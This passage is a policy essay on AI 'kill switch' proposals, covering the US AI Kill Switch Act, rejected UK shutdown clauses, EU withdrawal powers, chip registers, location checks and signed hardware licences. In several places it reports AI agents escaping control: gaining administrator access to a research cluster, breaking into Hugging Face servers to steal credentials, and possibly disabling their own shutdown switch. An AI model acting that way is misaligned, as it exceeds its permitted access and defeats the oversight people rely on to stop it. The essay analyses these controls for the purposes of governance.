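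Opponents also fear that attackers could use the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) warns of new dangers to the infrastructure that the economy relies on. This objection is weaker against the House bill than against a central button or a switch built into chips. As Anadolu points out, Homeland Security would get no access to developers' servers, and each company would carry out the orders it received. Hackers who could reach a company's shutdown controls under the bill could probably reach them today. A more realistic danger is that a company hurries to obey a forged order. Officials could reduce this risk by agreeing with companies in advance on how to confirm orders.

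IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the possibility that an agent might disable the switch. This is no longer far-fetched, since agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters in July. A developer would need a cutoff that its models cannot reach through the network, and CISA could require one in its rules.

Thierer also complains that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. That minimum is quite low, since the bill requires companies to maintain a switch but not to practise using it, and a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore escape a fine. But federal law now sets no minimum, and it is hard to see why a developer with a good switch would make it worse because the law required one. A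 false sense of security is a more plausible risk. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, says that developers with reliable controls will "deploy into higher-stakes markets". Deploying there would increase the harm if the controls were less reliable than they seemed.

A shutdown would also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that businesses could lose their workflows overnight. Another security executive in the same article expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they tend to depend on a single model. A hospital that used a covered model to check prescriptions would immediately have to return to its old procedure. The option of switching customers to an earlier version would prevent much of this harm, and Anthropic's older models did stay available in June.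 It works less well if the older model has the same fault, or if the customer has never tested its system with that model. Officials should require this backup, which would also make them less reluctant to use the switch when they need it.

### Public opinion and the bill's prospects

Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter AI rules, in which 86 percent of respondents supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Those respondents may not support letting a cabinet secretary use that ability. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cites a September poll in which about half of American adults wanted a pause in AI development.

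Members of Congress disagree more about who should control a kill switch than about whether to have one. The main alternatives differ on who would control it and how early anyone could act.

| Bill | Who decides to stop a system | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Homeland security secretary | After a covered incident |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senator John Kennedy) | The company | When the system becomes uncontrollable |
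| FRONTIER Act (Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan) | Commerce secretary | On "imminent catastrophic risk" |

Kennedy's version gives the government no new power, but it relies on the incentives that Vermeer doubts. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track it, and Senator Rand Paul blocked the request, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest, because the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work before any disaster, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It could therefore cover models that a company keeps to itself, but it would also let an official act on a prediction.

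In late November, Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. The Republican Brett Guthrie also supports a kill switch, and MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that both men see it as a way to control dangerous systems without slowing American developers.

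Lieu's position will be stronger in January, when Democrats take control of Congress and he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. President Trump is the larger obstacle because he could veto the bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that could hold the industry back. His administration also has little need for the bill, since it took two models offline in June without having to report to Congress.

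## Britain's rejected shutdown power and the European Union's power to withdraw a model

American officials could take Fable 5 offline everywhere because its developer is an American company. Britain and the European Union mostly use models made by American and Chinese companies, so a shutdown power is less useful to them. Britain's government rejected one in September 2026 and then proposed a power to investigate instead. The EU has been able to order a model off its market since August.

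### The "last-resort" clauses

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the British shutdown power in May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. He wanted to add it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends Britain's security rules for essential services to data centres. The campaign group ControlAI and eleven other MPs from several parties backed the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Commons passed the bill on 16 June without his clause. In August, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a fuller version of the clause in the House of Lords.

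Neither version would have created the power directly. Each would have allowed regulations that gave it to the secretary of state, the cabinet minister responsible. Under Clement-Jones's text, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), the minister could order a shutdown on reasonable grounds for believing that:

- something had compromised an important computer network
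- an AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or large-scale loss of life

The minister could therefore act before anyone died, but only once an attack or failure had begun. The clause also covered people using AI to attack a network, so the AI did not have to have escaped human control. Unlike California's proposal, the clause did not require the minister to choose the mildest measure that would work. The minister could close a whole data centre to stop one dangerous agent, even if the same building hosted a hospital's records.

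Sobel's version, set out in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), puts duties only on data centre operators. Clement-Jones's version also covers companies that offer AI systems to a substantial number of people in Britain, wherever the servers are, and adds prison terms of up to two years for breaking the rules.

Both required more preparation than the American bill, which requires no drills. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency drills. After a shutdown, they could restart only after reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another. This gave operators a definite way to end an order, but the clause set no time limit and did not specify who would decide whether those steps were adequate. A data centre could stay closed after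 the danger had passed because its paperwork was unfinished. The power itself had no expiry date.

The minister would have had to report an order and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days, and try to arrange a debate in each House. This check is faster than any in the American bill. The courts' role is less clear. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a decision in the High Court, but the proposal's text requires written notice only after officials have acted. The court could then confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation.

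Even that protection does not clearly cover the shutdown order. The duties to give notice and explain the right to go to court apply when officials enforce the rules on preparation, for example by closing the premises of an operator that has failed to install a switch. An operator that received a shutdown order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court decides whether a minister acted lawfully. Clement-Jones also added a subsection on penalties without updating the later cross-references, so his notice rule, read literally, refers to the list of penalties. Parliament could easily have fixed both faults, but they are in the part of the clause meant to restrain ministers.

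### Why ministers refused the power

On 11 September the government said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. Officials added that companies are responsible for developing safe products and that any further measures would have to be proportionate, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026).

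This is a good objection to using the power against a model in California, but a weaker reply to ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, who was thinking largely of British data centres. Computer Weekly quoted a post in which he said Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot stop such threats on its own soil. Britain can turn those data centres off. An attacker might move to servers in another country, but the move would take time, which the victims could use to respond.

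The government objected that the switch would not work, and did not argue that ministers might abuse it. It was not against restricting AI either. A week earlier, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In late August, the government had published plans for a power to order essential services to stop using technology from companies it considers a national security risk (MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026)).

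The bill also lets the secretary of state direct regulated organisations to reduce national security risks, and according to Mondaq these directions override other legal requirements. A minister could perhaps use one to make a hospital or power company stop using a particular AI model. If so, ministers rejected a shutdown power with a defined emergency and a seven-day report to Parliament but kept a looser power that could have some of the same effects.

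### The clause the government wrote

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised to look at stronger protections in the bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later the government tabled a clause that included at least a new regulatory power.

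The clause lets the government gather information about incidents that result from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but it does not appear to let ministers switch a model off. Ministers will settle the details in regulations after consulting the industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes wider powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

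Smith mainly objects to the bill's reach. The bill lets regulators designate a company as a critical supplier to an essential service, and it covers data centre operators that serve Britain, wherever they are based. An energy company that uses an American model, or builds on an open-weight one, might therefore bring the model's developer under British rules. An American company that publishes its weights for free could face inspection because a company it doesn't know about uses them.

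The clause received little scrutiny. The government tabled it on 19 October, at the last stage where the Lords could make substantial changes, and Smith expected the debate a week later to be the only real chance to examine it. But MPs also debated the bill in late November. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would catch, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Miller also objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. He has a commercial interest, since he runs the technology side of a firm that secures AI agents, but an agent that nobody watches does seem to fall outside the wording.

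The clause would let officials investigate only after an incident, so it would help them understand the next escape but would probably not warn them of it. According to Miller, companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all, so officials might never have heard of the escapes that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

The bill concentrates less power than a shutdown clause would, because a developer under investigation keeps its customers in the meantime. The risk is in what ministers later write into the regulations and how they use the findings. The bill had not yet become law around 1 December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming", soon after MPs had debated the Lords' additions.

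### How the European Union can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act treats the removal of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, as the last step of ordinary supervision, and has no emergency clause for such models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises their developers through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. In May the EU had postponed other deadlines in the Act but kept its scrutiny of the most powerful models, as *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) noted.

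A case would usually go through these steps:

1. **Information.** The Commission asks the developer for documents, such as its test results. An independent scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a risk.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model after consulting a board of the member states. It can appoint outside experts and demand access, including to source code.
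3. **Dialogue.** The AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.
4. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A systemic risk is one that arises from the abilities of the most powerful models and could affect the whole European market, for example through serious harm to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

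The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines under the American bill.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gives sellers of other products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to appeal. It must give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The developer can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but it stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

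If the Commission had used these powers to respond to the Fable 5 complaint on 12 June, and had not claimed urgency, it could not have ordered a withdrawal until about 26 June. By then Anthropic would have seen the reasons and answered them, and might have trained its new classifier. The delay would have been a serious problem if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as American officials believed. The urgency exception covers that possibility, but it also creates the weakness seen in the Pentagon case, because the officials who want to act before a hearing decide whether there is time for one.

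Article 93 also has an odd gap, because it requires more proof for ordering a developer to reduce a risk than for withdrawing a model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a withdrawal needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts require proportionate measures, so the Commission would be unwise to skip the evaluation before a withdrawal. The power is only four months old, so there is no record like that of America's emergency laws from which to judge how the Commission will use it.

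### Models that run on servers abroad

Suppose an American customer runs an agent on a developer's servers in Virginia, and it starts attacking hospitals in Leeds and Lyon. European officials would have these means of responding:

| Legal route | What starts it | What officials could do | Pressure on a developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clement-Jones's clause (rejected) | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk | Shut down an AI system or data centre | Prosecution, if somebody responsible is within reach |
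| British government's clause | An incident caused by loss of oversight or control of an agent | Gather information, inspect and test | Sanctions |
| EU AI Act | A breach of duties or a systemic risk | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Fines based on worldwide turnover |

None of these would reliably stop the agent. The AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative there. But a withdrawal only removes the model from the European market, and the customer in Virginia is outside it. Anthropic could comply by blocking European users, which is much easier than checking everyone's nationality, as the American order required. The attack on Lyon would continue, and a British order under Clement-Jones's clause would have had much the same result in Leeds.

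Market powers work better when the danger comes from local use, such as a model that helps people in France make weapons or gives bad medical advice to patients in Britain. Even then, a determined user could hide their location. A developer might agree to fix a model for all its customers to keep its European revenue, which may be the most useful concession the Commission can get. The most direct way to stop the agent in Virginia would be to persuade the company or the American government.

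This weakness also limits abuse. A British minister who used a shutdown power against a critic's preferred model could not remove it from other countries, where newspapers could still use it to report the story. In the worked sum, relying on foreign suppliers lowers both the harm the power averts and the harm its holder can do. But it exposes Britain to other governments' orders, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed.

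Some in the technology industry argue that a kill switch is not enough and that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). In June MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on that dependence (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

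### Do European rules delay new models?

Smith, citing a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warns that the government's clause could slow British access to the best models, which would hurt defenders as well as businesses. In October, for example, someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used by about 70 percent of websites.

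GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's EU and UK release with its American launch and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

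The study counts 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributes 56 of them, or 82 percent, mainly to regulation. Most of those seem to result from data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. These judgments rest partly on what companies chose to say, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit its product was not ready.

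Counting releases also overstates what Europeans missed, since many releases are minor. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model on a standard index of ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build on it from the first day. Delays have become rarer.

So the study gives Smith's warning only modest support. It shows that European law can delay a release, but the law responsible was mostly privacy law, and a power to investigate escaped agents would impose different requirements on developers. The study also cannot show how the EU's withdrawal power will affect release dates, because its data end in May 2026 and enforcement began in August. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take the risk of delay into account, which is sensible advice for the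 ministers who will write the British regulations.

The study found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in Europe in the first five months of 2026. The models Europeans could not freely get were those, such as Mythos, that developers gave only to selected users. In June the American order removed Fable 5 as well. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now keep more frontier AI from Europeans than Europe's own regulations do.

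## Chip registers, cloud customer checks and switches built into hardware

European regulators can do little about a model that runs on servers in Virginia, but a government with power over the chips in those servers might be able to control the model wherever it runs. This idea rests largely on a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who credit the researcher Tim Hwang with raising the subject in 2018. They wrote that officials can detect, withhold and count chips, and that few firms make them.

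Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so officials could control them without restricting phones, laptops or game consoles.

AI chips have been compared to uranium, which inspectors have tracked for decades with serial numbers, seals and site visits. The comparison fails in two ways. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation scanners at borders cannot detect them. And someone with a published bomb design still has to enrich uranium, but someone with published model weights can skip training, the stage that needs the most chips.

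### Why compute thresholds are weakening

Regulators have used the number of calculations in a training run as a stand-in for how dangerous the resulting model might be. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 calculations, and President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the improvement in training methods at about 400 percent a year, which is a fivefold gain if read literally. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below the EU threshold.

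Developers can also make a model more capable outside its main training run. Ball notes that thresholds written before the "reasoning" models of 2024 would have missed them, because much of their improvement came from further training after that run. A company can also train a large model, never release it, and sell a smaller one distilled from it.

If officials raise the compute threshold, it stops covering abilities that worried them a year earlier, but if they leave it alone, it gradually catches small firms with ordinary models. Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of particular models, which avoids having to update a threshold but misses a newcomer. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable model at any time will probably still need the most compute, so control over chips at least gives time to prepare defences.

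### A register of chips

A register would give each advanced AI chip a unique identifier and record who holds it from the factory until it is scrapped. It is the least intrusive tool because it doesn't record what a chip computes. It would also be fairly easy to start, since fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of roughly this class in 2023. Some proposals would have an international body keep the records, while others would use a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls.

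With a register, officials could notice missing chips and estimate how large a model a company or country could train. But a chip may not be where the register lists it. In March 2026 US prosecutors described a scheme to send servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in unmarked boxes. They allege that the smugglers diverted about $510 million of equipment in a few weeks in 2025 and set up replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

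The United States has no general chip register, but governments have started to collect some of the same information. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

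### Identity checks on cloud customers

A company that owns no chips can rent thousands of them, so a chip register alone would miss it. Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" rules, require cloud companies to find out who their large customers are, who owns them and what they want the computing for. The cloud company holds the records and passes on what the law requires. To bill customers, it already tracks how many chips each one uses, for how long and how they are connected, so it could flag a customer approaching a threshold without reading the customer's code or data.

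These checks could stop a sanctioned company from renting a large cluster under its own name. They work less well against customers who split a job among several cloud companies. According to a RAND model, a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 smaller jobs. To detect this, cloud companies would have to pool information about their customers, and the combined records would reveal far more about those customers than any one company's records do.

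The same November rule introduced such checks for part of the market. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies from China or other listed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers must keep records of a data centre's customer checks and treat its refusal to provide them as a warning sign. The rule can also cover chips installed years ago if the data centre starts renting them to a company from a listed country. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

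The limit is low enough to matter, because 750 H100s would take about 17 months to perform 10^25 calculations under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about the chip's speed and typical use. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of several countries. If it connected them for one training run, they would count as a single data centre, but enforcing this would depend on someone detecting the connection.

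The department's legal authority is less secure because it had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It had also asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsors said the 2018 export law does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)).

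The department issued its rule although the Senate had not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the department appears to be claiming wider authority through the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January. Congress may soon grant the department that authority, since the AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills attached to the annual defense bill, includes provisions on remote access.

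### Chips that report their location

A server at a known place can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore is really in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, the round trip from a Singapore server takes at least 30 milliseconds. A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one proves little because networks are often slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews a study by Brass and Aarne, who think a few dozen such servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

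Nvidia already does something similar with Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their servers and that sends data to a cloud service Nvidia runs. The software cannot switch a chip off. Until November it was voluntary, so a smuggler could decline it (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). Nvidia then made it a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and the department's inspectors will use it to verify the chips' identity and location.

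Besides location, Fleet Intelligence records how hard each chip is working, how much power it draws and how much data passes between chips. Researchers have used similar signals to distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to hide what they were running. A company that agrees to prove where its chips are may therefore also reveal when it is training a model. An inspector looking for smuggled chips does not need that information, and a rule on location checks could forbid collecting it.

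Congress is close to making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. A July draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) would also have accepted regular audits or certified inventories instead of a signal from the chip. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act in the final defense bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

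The chip industry's trade association had called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). That objection is hard to maintain for ordinary commercial use now that Nvidia has decided to impose location software on its own customers. It is still fair when a customer has a laboratory and a strong reason to cheat.

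### Chips that need a renewed licence

The most intrusive tool is a chip that runs at full speed only while it has permission. The chip stores a digital licence, signed by a regulator or a body it appoints, and a counter that falls as the chip computes. When the counter runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets a new signature. In a RAND design, it would drop to 1 percent of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so part of the idea has a commercial precedent.

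One design scatters about 10,000 locks across the chip, each controlling some essential function. At about 40,000 transistors each, the locks would use 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design seals a guard processor in a case with the AI chip and destroys its secrets if anyone opens it. The single case is easier to protect than the many locks, but the locks are harder to disable all at once.

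The licence issuer would learn at least which chips were active and how much they had computed, and could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had been smuggled or used to break a rule. Under a law like the AI Kill Switch Act, an official must justify a shutdown order and send it to somebody who can contest it. A licence, however, expires without any order, like a government power with a sunset clause, and the owner has to ask for it back.

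No American law requires such chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for that bill, quotes a clause under which nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The page says the text explicitly forbids a kill switch, but the clause it quotes does not. A later law could still require such mechanisms, and it would be easier to carry out because exported chips would already have a secure means of identification under the act.

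### How much of this engineers can build

Much of the writing on these tools comes from lawyers and policy researchers, who rarely ask whether a mechanism exists. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester assesses 20 mechanisms: seven that monitor computing, six that verify claims about it and seven that enforce rules. He rates each by how far the published engineering has advanced, on a scale adapted from the one engineers use to rate the readiness of new technology. Some mechanisms get more than one rating because a simple version is closer to being ready than a secure one.

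| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working system or prototype exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | It needs engineering but no new science | Chip registers, customer identity checks, location checks by software |
| Requires research and development | It is plausible but has no working prototype | Counting calculations on the chip, proofs of how a developer trained a model, hardware licences |
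| Speculative | It is only a concept | Training runs that need several parties' approval |

Ansari's main finding is that the existing mechanisms suit a government regulating companies at home, while those that rival countries would need to verify a treaty are the least developed. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. They might therefore not be in wide use until 2034, and he thinks that by some point between 2032 and 2036, chip production may have spread too widely for anyone to impose them.

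The ratings are one author's reading of public documents, and he did not survey other engineers. Chipmakers and intelligence agencies may be further ahead than published work suggests. The broad ranking is still convincing because it depends mostly on whether anyone has built each mechanism.

He also considers who would attack the hardware. A company trying to avoid a fee would mostly look for software flaws, and existing techniques can stop much of that. A criminal group with physical access to a chip could disturb the power supply at the right moment to make the chip accept an invalid licence. A state could cut open a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. It would do better to plant a hidden flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip in the batch.

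### The same tools in other hands

Nothing in the four tools limits them to safety uses. A register can help a censor as easily as a regulator, and whoever runs a licence server can stop a laboratory's chips for ignoring a safety test or for displeasing a minister. Sastry and colleagues observe that cloud companies do not seem to have used their existing power for political ends, but these companies do not yet control hardware that others have bought.

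A remote switch would also give power to the countries that make chips, mainly the United States. An American licensing authority could stop data centres in Canada or Brazil without entering either country, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants with the consent of their governments and cannot shut them down remotely. The Fable 5 shutdown deprived allied countries of two models, but withholding a hardware licence could deprive them of every model they run on American chips, including ones they trained themselves.

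Governments that see this coming have a reason to buy elsewhere. A former congressman who opposes the chip bills writes in Townhall that after Congress put commercial satellites under arms export rules in 1998, foreign manufacturers advertised satellites free of American parts. He also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Existing export controls and China's own industrial policy probably explain much of that growth, so it is weak evidence about the effect of location checks. The satellite case is a closer comparison because the buyers were friendly countries avoiding American control. If enough of them did the same with chips, the switch would work only on the countries that still bought American ones.

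Attackers could also target the switch. Anyone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and anyone who knocked the licence server offline for long enough could stop legitimate ones. Hospitals and banks now run software on these chips, and a chip that stops by default would do so whether a regulator refused to renew its licence or a cable broke. A longer licence period reduces this danger but delays a regulator's shutdown. A weekly licence leaves a rogue system up to seven days to operate, more than the two days OpenAI's agents needed to get into Hugging Face's servers and steal credentials.

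### Dividing the switch

One response is to require several signatures, as Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in a January 2025 essay, mainly as a way to enforce a temporary worldwide halt. Each industrial AI chip would need signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would authorize every chip in the world, so the bodies could not shut down some chips and leave others running. This would remove a censor's main use for the switch, singling somebody out, but it would also prevent the bodies from stopping one reckless laboratory. The switch would therefore be useful only in a danger serious enough to justify stopping everyone.

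Sastry and colleagues describe a more selective version, in which a large training run would start only after every party had approved it. They compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorised person. They warn that this can concentrate power as easily as divide it, because anybody with a veto could block a useful technology or demand something in return for approval. Nobody has built a prototype. According to Ansari, designers have not settled who would choose the signatories, how the signatories would store their keys or what should happen when one does not respond.

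Other designs limit what the authority can learn. A chip could check its own work against a rule and report only yes or no. Nuclear inspectors use similar devices, called information barriers, to check a warhead without seeing its design. Nvidia's H100 already has a sealed area that can prove to an outsider which program ran inside it. But the technology Ansari reviewed did not yet work across many chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into Intel's equivalent for ordinary processors.

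In another method, the developer would keep evidence for inspectors. During training, the chips would regularly save copies of the model's weights and record a short digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would later pick a few stretches of the run, rerun them from the saved copies and check whether the fingerprints matched. They could do this on a computer that both sides trust, so the weights would never reach the inspectors' own machines. Nobody has yet proved that the record would be impossible to forge.

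These methods protect the developer's secrets but do not limit what officials may ask. One proposed check is proof that a model never trained on a forbidden set of documents. A government could use this to keep instructions for making pathogens out of a model, or just as easily to keep out accounts of a massacre. In either case, it could reliably confirm compliance without reading the training data.

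### Three signatures out of five

Suppose that a chip runs for another week only if at least three of five authorities sign, and that the five are the United States, the European Union, Japan, India and China. No two of them could stop the chips or keep them running without a third. Suppose also that each authority has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of falling into the wrong hands in a given year, through a stolen key, a bribe or a bad government.

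With five independent authorities, the chance that at least three go wrong in the same year is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², plus two much smaller terms, or about 0.12 percent. The table compares this with the chance for one authority and for a rule that requires all three of its authorities, like Buterin's.

| Signatures needed | Chance that bad signers can stop the chips | Chance that bad signers can keep them running in a real emergency |
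|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring all three signatures to keep the chips running makes them very easy to stop, which suits people who fear AI more than they fear the signatories. Requiring three of five protects about equally against wrongly stopping the chips and wrongly letting them run, and cuts the risk to roughly a fortieth of what it would be with a single authority.

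Most of that gain depends on the authorities being independent. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year that Washington could press the European Union and Japan into voting with it, the risk rises about 18-fold, to about 2.1 percent. Such pressure is plausible. The Match Act, the third chip bill attached to the defense bill, directs American officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then to impose the controls on foreign companies anyway. Five signatories from one alliance might amount to only one or two independent ones.

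The signatures also give no protection when the authorities agree. Rival governments may all dislike a model that helps citizens evade surveillance. If licences go to individual chips, three authorities could cut off the people who run that model while every other data centre kept running. A war or network failure that prevented three authorities from signing would also stop the chips, even if none of them had refused.

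A chip manufacturer that left a hidden way past the lock, or a government that forced it to, would not need any of the five keys. Chips sold before the lock existed would also keep running without anyone's signature.

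## Proposals for a worldwide halt and the surveillance to enforce it

The worldwide halt Buterin had in mind would be the largest emergency power anyone has proposed for AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave the most general argument for power on that scale. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

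Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Physicists did not know that until they did the work, so he thinks humanity was lucky.

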